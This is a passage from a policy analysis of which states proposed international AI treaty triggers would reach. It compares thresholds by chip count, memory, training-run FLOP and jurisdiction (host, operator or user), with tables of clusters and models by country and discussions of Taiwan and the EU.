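A treaty could add up all the AI chips in a country instead of looking for its largest site. The clearest example of the difference is Japan, whose largest confirmed cluster has 6,128 chips. Adding the other six confirmed machines on Epoch AI's list that have more than about 900 H100-equivalents brings the total to about 16,400:

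| Machine | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 |
| ABCI-Q | 2,048 |
| SoftBank CHIE-2 | 2,040 |
| SoftBank CHIE-3 | 2,040 |
| Sakura Internet, Ishikari | 2,016 |
| Miyabi | 1,120 |
| TSUBAME4.0 | 960 |
| Total | 16,352 |

Japan would pass 10,000 if its sites were counted together, but no single site would. France, with a total of about 12,700, and Finland, with about 11,800, would also pass, but only if the "likely" clusters exist. The confirmed French machines add up to 4,500.

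Finland's count also depends on whether a treaty counts H100s by cluster, by site or across the whole country. Nebius has two clusters at the same address in Mäntsälä, one of 8,000 H100s and one of 1,520. If they do not overlap, the site has 9,520, just short of 10,000. Counting each cluster separately would give at most 8,000, and counting all of Finland would give 11,800.

These totals include only the compute on the list. If Pilz and colleagues recorded at most 20% of each country's compute, as they did for the world, then any country with 2,000 H100-equivalents on the list would have at least 10,000. Sixteen countries other than Malaysia and Canada have more than 2,000 on the list, Canada has exactly 2,000, and Malaysia is above the threshold anyway. A trigger of 10,000 by national total could therefore reach about 18 states, compared with the five confirmed by site. This estimate is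 probably somewhat too high, because the list is likely to be more complete for public supercomputers, which make up most of the known compute in countries such as Spain and Switzerland.

At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the difference would be even larger. The threshold would certainly reach China. Europe has an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 million in total, so if ten European countries shared that equally, each would have 130,000 to 260,000. No confirmed cluster in Europe has more than 24,000.

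A threshold of sixteen, applied to a country's total, would cover almost any country with a few research groups, since three servers in three different cities would be enough to trigger it.

A government can't avoid a trigger based on its national total by spreading its chips across sites. Under a limit of 10,000 chips per site, a company could build five sites of 9,500 each, so the treaty would need a separate rule against splitting. But a national total is hard to check from outside. Inspectors can look for one large site in satellite images, whereas Japan's total is known only because the owners of seven machines published their numbers. A state that didn't disclose its smaller clusters could appear to be below the trigger, and the inspectors who might find those clusters could enter only after the trigger was exceeded.

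The two rules also differ in which sites inspectors could visit once a state crosses the threshold. A site-based rule might open only the large site. A rule based on a national total gives no obvious basis for limiting inspections to particular sites, so Japan might have to admit inspectors to all seven machines, and perhaps to much smaller ones. Governments would need to specify in the treaty which sites are open to inspection.

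### Counting memory

The memory limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is based on 80 GB for each of sixteen H100s. It can be scaled up to the other levels at the same rate, so the limit at 10,000 H100s would be 800,000 GB.

Measured this way, several older or unusual machines look much larger. These figures use the manufacturers' memory sizes:

| Machine | State | By speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
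| HPC6, owned by the oil company Eni | Italy | 2,700 | 22,200 |
| LUMI | Finland | 2,300 | 19,100 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 4,400 | 11,100 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,100 | 10,800 |
| Aramco and Groq, Dammam | Saudi Arabia | 7,500 | 57 |

At the 10,000 threshold, Italy, Finland and Japan would join the list, raising it from five confirmed states to eight. All three already have the machines, so this doesn't depend on plans or rumours. At the 100,000 threshold, counting memory could add China. If Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB per chip, its memory would equal that of about 169,000 H100s.

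If memory replaced speed, Saudi Arabia's cluster of Groq chips in Dammam would instead drop from the 1,000 level to the lowest one. The chips are built to run finished models very quickly and hold only 0.23 GB each, so all 19,725 together have about as much memory as 57 H100s.

A machine's memory mostly determines how large a model it can hold, and its speed determines how quickly it can train or run one. A rule that used either measure, as Scher and colleagues propose, would reach every state that meets the threshold for memory or speed. However, a memory limit would bring more old scientific computers under inspection, and companies don't train frontier models on these.

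### Where the list shortens fastest

The confirmed list falls from 18 states to five between 1,000 and 10,000, a bigger drop than between any other pair of neighbouring levels. Intermediate levels show where the states leave:

| Trigger above | Confirmed states | States that have dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | |
| 1,100 | 14 | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand |
| 2,000 | 11 | France, Denmark, United Arab Emirates |
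| 5,000 | 7 | Spain, Italy, India, Finland |
| 10,000 | 5 | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 25,000 | 3 | Germany, Switzerland |
| 100,000 | 2 | China |

The number of states covered falls most sharply when the threshold rises from 1,000 to 1,100 chips. This removes four states, because companies often buy H100s in sets of 128 eight-chip servers, or 1,024 chips. A negotiator who picked 1,000 as a convenient round number would include all four by a margin of 24 chips.

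Some of this precision comes from old data. Israel probably expanded its cluster to 2,048 chips in 2024, and companies in Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand have announced larger ones. With complete and current figures, the steep drop in the number of states would probably come at a higher threshold. The number might fall even faster between thresholds of 16 and 100 chips, from more than a hundred states to a few dozen, but small clusters are too poorly documented to tell.

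## Which states training-run triggers would reach

A training-run trigger would reach a different set of states from a possession trigger. Malaysia probably has one of the largest AI data centres in the world, but public sources record no large model that a Malaysian developer trained from scratch. No site in Saudi Arabia is confirmed to have 1,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI credits the state oil company, Aramco, with a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

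Public evidence shows training runs above 10^26 FLOP by developers based in one state, above 10^25 by developers in four, and above 10^24 by developers in nine. Inspectors would have to go where the training happens, though, and developers often don't say where that is.

### A run ends and the hardware stays

A data centre stands for years, but a training run usually lasts weeks or months and could be much shorter. At the chip speeds and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, Colossus 2 could in theory finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two hours and one of 10^26 in under a day. Inspectors who waited for a run to reach the trigger would arrive too late, so Scher and colleagues would require each state to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

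The draft's precedent for such a limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty limited the size of individual tests but did not limit the number of warheads.

A state can also have many chips and train nothing large on them. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI. According to Poleg's dashboard *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, with data to August 2026, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, but developers outside those two countries account for almost none of the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

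### The states above each level

Outsiders can estimate the size of a run from two numbers that many developers publish. One is the number of parameters, and the other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

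The table gives one large, documented model for each state. The estimates for the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia are from Epoch AI, and the others come from applying the formula to the developers' own figures.

| Developer's state | Model and developer | Training FLOP | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok 4, xAI | 5 × 10^26 | July 2025 |
| China | Doubao-pro, ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2024 |
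| France | Mistral Large 2, Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | July 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain, Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | March 2024 |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B, ETH Zurich and partners | 6.3 × 10^24 | September 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, Technology Innovation Institute | 3.8 × 10^24 | September 2023 |
| Spain | ALIA-40B, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | about 2 × 10^24 | 2025 |
| South Korea | A.X K1, SK Telecom | 2 × 10^24 or more | winter 2025–26 |
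| Japan | PLaMo-100B, Preferred Networks | 1.2 × 10^24 | October 2024 |

Canada probably belongs on the list too. The Toronto company Cohere released Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, in March 2025 but did not publish the number of training tokens. A model of that size passes 10^24 FLOP after training on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is not many by recent standards. Israel and Russia are plausible additions for similar reasons, because of AI21 Labs and the bank Sber.

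The United Kingdom's place depends on whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent, counts as British. If it does, the United Kingdom would be above 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch AI estimates that training the company's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

None of the four Chinese models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was trained with more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Chinese developers have since had access to much more hardware. In theory, Huawei's Horinger site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two to six weeks, so any forecast of which states a 10^26 trigger would reach should include China.

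### More models, mostly from the same states

Epoch AI's latest model-by-model list, from mid-2025, had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers four, Mistral two and Aramco one. Epoch thought another 22 models were below the line but could not rule out that they were above it. At about the same time, Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP.

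Those counts are now out of date. The first model Epoch placed above 10^26 was Grok-3, from February 2025. That May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one). If that projection is right, adding these models to the old list gives about 60 above 10^25, with a range of about 40 to 110 across the scenarios. The true number should be somewhat higher, because this sum omits new models between 10^25 and 10^26.

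*AI Sovereignty* (2026) summarises Epoch's data and is the best starting point for estimating how many models pass 10^24 FLOP. The summary covers 48 notable models from 2024, with a median of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 37 from 2025, with a median of 4 × 10^24. So perhaps 25 to 35 notable models pass 10^24 each year. Epoch knew of about twice as many large models as it classed as notable, which suggests 50 to 70 a year in all. Adding these to the mid-2025 count gives roughly 120 to 200 models today. This extrapolation could easily be off by half.

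The projections may be too high for the largest runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary page still named Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after its release, though parts of the page may be out of date because it also names New Carlisle as the largest data centre, which is no longer true. Companies may have found cheaper ways to improve their models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers spent heavily on making training more efficient, and evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Companies may also be disclosing less. Informal guesses put the largest models of 2026 slightly above 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would ban training, but outsiders can't confirm them.

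Growth in the number of models adds few states. The 37 models from 2025 in *AI Sovereignty* total about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 would make up nearly two-thirds of that.

### Sovereign models

Newcomers are more likely to come from government programmes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which governments back with substantial public money for national strategic reasons. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 21 such projects training models from scratch in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. All are below the frontier.

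One of them, South Korea's A.X K1, has enough published detail for two independent estimates. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token, and the training text was about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Estimating from the hardware gives a higher figure. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days, which comes to between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, depending on how efficiently they ran. Either way, South Korea's run falls between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The company would have broken the ban that Scher and colleagues propose but would not have needed a licence under Miotti and colleagues' system.

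Most of the other 20 are probably smaller. A threshold of 10^22 would still cover nearly all of them, because a model with 7 billion parameters passes it after training on about 240 billion tokens, and hardly any national model would be trained on less text. A threshold of 10^24 is a hundred times higher. Apertus and A.X K1 exceed it, and perhaps five to eight of the 21 do in total. Some of these would be in the same state, since South Korea's programme alone began with five competing teams.

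The draft by Scher and colleagues counts further training of an existing model as a training run, so governments that adapt someone else's model could also trigger inspections. CNAS tracks about 63 model projects. It knows the starting model for 25 of them, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 24 billion more tokens takes 10^22 FLOP. Training it on 240 billion more takes 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to ban modifying older models.

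The states with training runs above 10^22 FLOP are therefore the hardest to count. Epoch AI's list of large models starts at 10^23, so it omits runs between 10^22 and 10^23 that inspectors would have to approve. By the formula above, university and research consortia in Finland (Poro), Italy (Minerva) and Sweden (GPT-SW3) have each trained a model using between about 8 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Since sixteen H100s are enough to pass 10^22, the full list of states could be nearly as long as the list for a trigger based on possessing sixteen H100s.

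| Training above | Developers' states with a documented model | Plausible further states |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1: United States | China, United Kingdom |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4: the United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | United Kingdom |
| 10^24 FLOP | 9: the four above, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, Spain, South Korea, Japan | Canada, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom |
| 10^22 FLOP | at least 12: the nine above, Finland, Italy, Sweden | dozens |

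Developers in these states have already trained such a model. A treaty would apply to new runs, so a state that trained one model in 2023 and then stopped would not be inspected. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, complying states would have no runs above 10^24 apart from approved exceptions, and inspectors would focus on runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

### Where the run took place

Public country counts are based on where a model's developer is rather than where the chips are. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each model to the country of its authors' institutions, and counts a model with authors in two countries for both. Poleg divides such a model's compute equally between the two countries.

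Epoch's underlying database has fields for the developer's country, the cloud company and the data centre used for training, according to a copy hosted on the data site DataHub. The copy doesn't show how often Epoch could fill in the data centre.

At least three of the nine models in the table of developers have a named training site. xAI trained Grok 4 in Memphis, the Swiss developers used the Alps machine in Lugano, and the Spanish developers used MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. For the other six, the published information mostly gives only the type of chip or the company that rented it out. The scientific machines are the easiest to trace, as with the hardware.

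Falcon 180B is the clearest case in which the two locations differ. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. The institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s in Amazon's P4d machines and reported using about 7 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the training run therefore implies that they ran at 48% of peak, which is realistic.

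Amazon once offered those machines in only five countries, none of them in the Gulf. The Oxford census a month after Falcon's release found no AI chips for rent in the Emirates. Unless Amazon made a private arrangement, the run took place abroad. Under a 10^24 trigger in 2023, inspectors would have gone to one of those five countries, although every public count lists Falcon as Emirati.

A treaty could be worded to apply to both the state that hosts a training run and the state where the developer is based. Scher and colleagues would forbid each state to permit large runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could cover a laboratory based in Abu Dhabi as well as a data centre in Virginia. But the inspectors would work at the training facility, so only the host state would have to admit them.

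### What domestic thresholds have revealed

Governments have already written training thresholds into domestic law, which gives some idea of how such a trigger would work. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Mistral is the only EU developer with a documented model above the threshold, so most of the companies affected are American.

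The American federal threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Grok-3, the first released model publicly known to exceed that threshold, came out four weeks later. xAI must have done much of the training before the revocation and may have had to report it, but such reports were confidential.

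The order also had a hardware rule for clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a network speed of 100 Gbit/s. xAI's original Colossus cluster opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which have a combined speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, about 1% below the rule's computing limit.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP, and New York has adopted the same figure. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, so it presumably considers itself above the threshold. This is useful evidence because Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's largest model, was speculative.

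The laws have made some information about companies public, but almost none about location. A developer can comply fully without saying which country its chips are in. *Hardware-Level Governance* adds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking reported compute or finding unreported runs. Counts of who has crossed 10^25 FLOP still come from outsiders such as Epoch.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the EU Act nor the executive order imposes any duty for running a finished model, and a treaty with similar thresholds might have the same gap. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. A state could therefore have systems that worry inspectors while staying below the training trigger.

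### How far off the estimates could be

Which states are on the 10^25 list depends on estimates with wide margins of error. Epoch AI labelled nine of its 33 models "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". It gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Its wider database treats a "confident" estimate as accurate within a factor of three, a "likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one within a factor of thirty.

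If a company publishes neither a model's parameter count nor its number of training tokens, Epoch often estimates the training compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models where it knows both, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's scores. In tests on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. It put DeepSeek-v2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed that model above the EU threshold.

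An error like that matters little for the United States, which has more than two dozen models on the list. France has two, both with low-precision estimates, and the larger would drop below 10^25 if the true figure were less than half the estimate. Saudi Arabia's place is even less certain, because its only model is 10% above the line and the estimate comes from Aramco's announced parameter count and dataset size. A run of that size takes well over a thousand H100s for three months, and the largest known Saudi cluster from that period, the Groq one in Dammam, was not built for training. Aramco may have used private machines or trained abroad, or the estimate may be too high. A 10^25 trigger would therefore clearly reach the United States and China and probably France, but it is doubtful that it would reach Saudi Arabia.

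The opposite error is harder to assess. Epoch can list only models that somebody has announced, and its researchers expect to miss fewer of the largest models than of the smaller ones. Models from a military laboratory that never published its work would not appear. An inspector with site access would have much better information than Epoch, but only in states that had reported the run.

### What counts as one run

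A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then refines it with examples, feedback and practice problems (post-training). Post-training used to add little compute. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model for GPT-5, and used less training compute in total than for GPT-4.5. The more compute developers put into post-training, the more it matters whether a threshold counts the two stages together.

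The rules differ on this. Scher and colleagues set separate limits for each run, so on the draft's wording a developer could keep pretraining just under 10^24 FLOP and then add several post-training runs of just under 10^23 each. They put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, at about 4 × 10^24. Both numbers are rounded, but post-training probably took several times 10^23 FLOP, well above the draft's limit for a post-training run.

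California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training total. Epoch counts V3 and R1 as one model, to avoid listing hundreds of variants. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original's compute.

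Whether a rule adds training stages together or looks at each run separately could determine whether it reaches Switzerland. Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 3.7 × 10^24 of post-training on the same computers in Lugano would bring the total to about 10^25, the EU's level. Switzerland would then become the fifth state to reach that level under a rule that adds the stages together, but not under one that looks at each run separately, because neither stage would reach it alone.

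## When the hardware, the operator and the user belong to different states

The partners in Stargate UAE announced in May 2025 that the Emirati company G42 would build the site in Abu Dhabi and that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. OpenAI would also be the main user. Once the first phase opens, a trigger at any of the five hardware levels would bring inspectors to the Emirates to examine what American companies do with American chips. A list of inspected states based on territory can therefore include a state that doesn't run the machines or decide what they compute.

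American companies have commercial reasons to build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive countries for data centres. In its model, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million, or over 5% of its total value, so companies go where they can get power quickly.

### Location, ownership and chip-maker

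Hawkins and colleagues found AI chips for rent in 33 countries and territories. They divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supplied the chips.

Of the 33 countries on the list, only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" have a domestic company running AI data centres on home soil, according to the passage that ITPro quotes. The European companies in the census are OVHcloud (French), Hetzner (German) and Exoscale (Swiss), so there can't be many more than five such countries. Even these national labels are debatable. Exoscale, for example, belongs to the Austrian telecoms group A1, whose largest shareholder is Mexico's América Móvil.

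American companies run 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies run 39 and European companies run six, according to The Decoder. The United States has 26 of the regions and China has 22, which leaves 84 in other countries. European companies run at most six of those 84, so American or Chinese companies run at least 78.

That result depends partly on the gaps in the census, since smaller local cloud companies and most public supercomputers are in domestic hands.

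Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips, and American chip-makers account for over 95% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford data. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate is similar, with Chinese-made chips at 4% to 5% of the world's AI compute. Knowing who made a chip does little to help decide where inspectors should go, but the United States can use its chip-makers' position to control chip exports to countries where it has no other authority.

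### Who runs data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider set of projects than the cloud census did. For each of 193 countries, they asked an AI search tool whether the country had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as national data centres or supercomputers, and then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. They left out the United States because they wanted to know how much authority it might have over data centres elsewhere.

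A company counted as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. Chip numbers are unpublished for most projects, so investment value served as a proxy for compute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
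| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the recorded investment. On average, each has about four times as much investment as the other projects.

These shares are uncertain because many projects have no identified operator. American companies' share of investment is 48% if they run none of those projects and 84% if they run all of them. Dividing the unknown investment in the same proportions as the known investment gives 75%. Domestic companies' share could likewise be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some of the projects without an identified operator were still being planned and had not yet announced one. Inspectors would have nothing to visit at those projects.

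They also report that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment. This is a little too high because it adds the American and Chinese shares together, and some of the Chinese share belongs to companies operating in China. The preprint, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), puts Chinese companies outside China at 1% of investment, so the foreign total should be about 49%.

The same breakdown shows that the dataset covers little of China. Chinese companies run 8% of its 775 projects, and 6% of the 775 are Chinese-run projects in other countries. That leaves about 2%, or roughly 15 projects, with an identified Chinese operator inside China, where SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 facilities.

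Investment value is also a rough proxy for compute, because it includes land and buildings, and a dollar buys more compute in some countries than in others. The researchers did not adjust for inflation, although some of the projects date from 2008. The weighted figures exclude projects with no published value and include the full value of planned projects, even if they are never built. In Malaysia, 30% of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations.

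Richardson and colleagues use the 48% to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some authority over. They start from an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American territory and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. But the 54% covers large cloud data centres of all kinds, not just AI hardware. Epoch's customs-based figures put 72% of AI compute in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. Applying the range of 48% to 84% only to the 18% gives an American total of 81% to 87%. The weakest step is assuming that investment in data centres of all kinds is a fair guide to who runs the AI chips.

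### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

International law recognises several grounds on which a state can claim authority, or jurisdiction. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act.

The Emirati and American governments could both make valid claims to jurisdiction over Stargate UAE and disagree about what should happen there. The Emirati government controls who enters the country and the site, and it could cut off the electricity. The American government could order Oracle to hand over records or stop serving a customer, and could punish the company in the United States if it refused. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim to jurisdiction isn't the same as control, which depends on enforcement power,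 existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

Governments already use the nationality principle for data. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) explain in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* that the US Cloud Act of 2018 can let American authorities obtain data that American companies hold in any country, and that lawyers think China's National Intelligence Law has similar effects. Either government could also make its cloud companies refuse service to people or organisations under sanctions. These powers would help inspectors who need records of chip use, but they don't give anyone the right to enter a building in another country.

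### The list under each rule

A treaty could assign a data centre to the state where it stands, to the state of the company that runs it, or to the state of whoever uses the chips. These three cases give quite different answers:

| | Host state | Operator's state | User's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | UAE | United States | United States |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Malaysia | Singapore | not public |
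| Falcon 180B training run, 2023 | probably one of Amazon's five locations | United States | UAE |

DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore but began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. It mainly provides buildings, power and cooling, so the chips inside may belong to a tenant or to a cloud company in another country. A treaty would have to specify which of these companies counts as the operator.

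Moving every confirmed site from its host state to the home state of the company or institution that runs it changes the list as follows:

| Trigger above | By host | By operator | Changes under the operator rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 2 | Malaysia leaves, Singapore joins |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | Malaysia leaves, Singapore joins |
| 1,000 | 18 | 16 | Malaysia, Israel and Thailand leave, Vietnam joins |
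| 16 (named states only) | 24 | 17 | Australia, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden also leave |

If clusters are assigned to the operator's state, Israel leaves the list because Nvidia, an American company, runs Israel-1. The Bangkok cluster belongs to GreenNode, part of the Vietnamese technology group VNG. The Netherlands might join the list at a threshold of 1,000, because Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam and runs clusters in Finland.

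The difference is small at the higher levels, where most of the confirmed machines outside the United States are public supercomputers run by domestic institutions. It grows at the lowest level because the only evidence for some states is a cloud region run by an American or Chinese company. Some of the five states that drop out at that level surely have a university cluster big enough to bring them back in.

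A list by user would be the hardest to compile, because often only the operator knows who its customers are. The nearest public equivalent is the list of developers by country, which has nine states above 10^24 FLOP. A list by user could also include states with no AI chips. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing, so customers in many countries use American companies' machines. The Decoder mentions two Kenyan start-ups, Qhala and Amini, that work at night because renting foreign capacity is cheaper then. A bigger Kenyan developer could cross a training-run trigger without any chips in Kenya.

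The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese entities that rent chips overseas depends on the user's nationality. To the extent that it works, it does so because the United States can put pressure on the companies that supply the chips. Inspectors who relied on the user's state would be asking for access to a country where there might be nothing to inspect.

### Whose consent inspectors need

The best argument for using territory is that only the host state can let inspectors in. If it refuses, the operator's government has no lawful way to send them. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking them remotely aren't ready. They would therefore need visas, security clearances and probably an office near the site.

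A data centre's location is also harder to manipulate than a company's nationality. A company can move its headquarters, sell a subsidiary or set up a new one in a state outside the treaty, but it cannot easily move a data centre out of Johor.

A host state may know very little about what happens inside a foreign company's data centre. Under a purely territorial treaty, Malaysia would be responsible for workloads it can't see, while the state with legal power over the operator might have no duty. The operator has the customer records and the chip inventory, and can switch the machines off. Richardson and colleagues build on earlier proposals that operators should keep records for governments, check AI companies' commitments and enforce rules.

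Adding the operator's state would also close a gap in a site-based trigger. Suppose a company has nine sites of 9,500 H100-equivalents in nine countries. None of the nine host states would exceed a threshold of 10,000, although the company would have 85,500 in total. Its home government could require it to report the total, and inspectors could then ask whether the sites work together.

Scher and colleagues would deal with states that refuse to join mainly through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by economic sanctions and possibly stronger measures. If an American company ran a data centre in such a state, Washington could also order the company to report what it was doing there, or to leave.

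The objection to giving the operator's state a formal role is political. Many governments pay for domestic data centres to depend less on foreign powers, and such a role would confirm that dependence in a treaty. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China were much less likely to host cloud companies from that power, even after accounting for trade. Such a country would probably not welcome inspectors from the same power, and the draft by Scher and colleagues explicitly supports independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. For these reasons, Richardson and colleagues expect that a government would have to negotiate with the host state before using its authority over an operator abroad.

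The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines the two approaches. Its inspection duty covers nuclear material on a state's territory and material under its jurisdiction or control anywhere else. An AI treaty could do the same by making the host state responsible for entry and the operator's state responsible for records. This would add only Singapore to the list of confirmed states at the 100,000 and 10,000 thresholds, bringing the totals to three and six, and only Vietnam at 1,000, bringing the total to 19.

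### Taiwan

Taiwan has a confirmed cluster just above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and TSMC's factories there make almost all of the world's advanced AI chips. A treaty that tracks chips from the factory onwards, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, couldn't work without access to Taiwan. But China would be one of the treaty's two leading members, and it regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Counting Taiwan as part of China would reduce the number of states above a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents from 18 to 17, but the government in Taipei controls the cluster and the factories and would be unlikely to admit inspectors on Beijing's authority.

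Nuclear inspectors have worked around this problem for more than fifty years. Taiwan isn't a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has recognised Beijing as China's only representative since 1971. The agency still inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under several agreements, including a three-way agreement with the United States, and describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental.

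An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. The draft by Scher and colleagues assigns inspections to a technical body, which could make its own agreement with Taipei, with the United States as a third party. Beijing has tolerated the nuclear version, though it might see access to TSMC's factories as a bigger concession.

The nuclear case also shows how much the third party matters. Inspections alone had not ended Taiwan's secret weapons research. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of it, and American pressure made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

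### The European Union

The European Union could join as a single party or its 27 members could join separately. Six members have a confirmed site above 1,000 H100-equivalents: Germany, Spain, Italy, Finland, France and Denmark. Counting the EU as one party would cut the list of states at that threshold from 18 to 13. At a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, nine of the 24 named states are EU members, so the list would fall to 16. At 10,000 the length of the list would not change, because Germany is the only EU member on it.

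If the trigger applied to a party's total compute, counting the EU as one party would have the opposite effect on many of its members. Europe has an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Even a tenth of the lower figure would put the EU above 100,000, and inspectors might then be able to visit sites in every member state, including small ones such as Malta that have no known large AI cluster.

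European institutions already make it harder to assign computing power to a single state. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg, owns the supercomputers JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, while national centres in Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain run them. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. The ownership requirements depend on whether a company is European, not on whether it is French or German.

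Each EU member is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its own right, but the members without nuclear weapons have a joint inspection agreement with the IAEA through Euratom, the European nuclear community, which has its own inspectors. A similar AI agreement could include all 27 EU members as separate parties and still rely on one European inspectorate.

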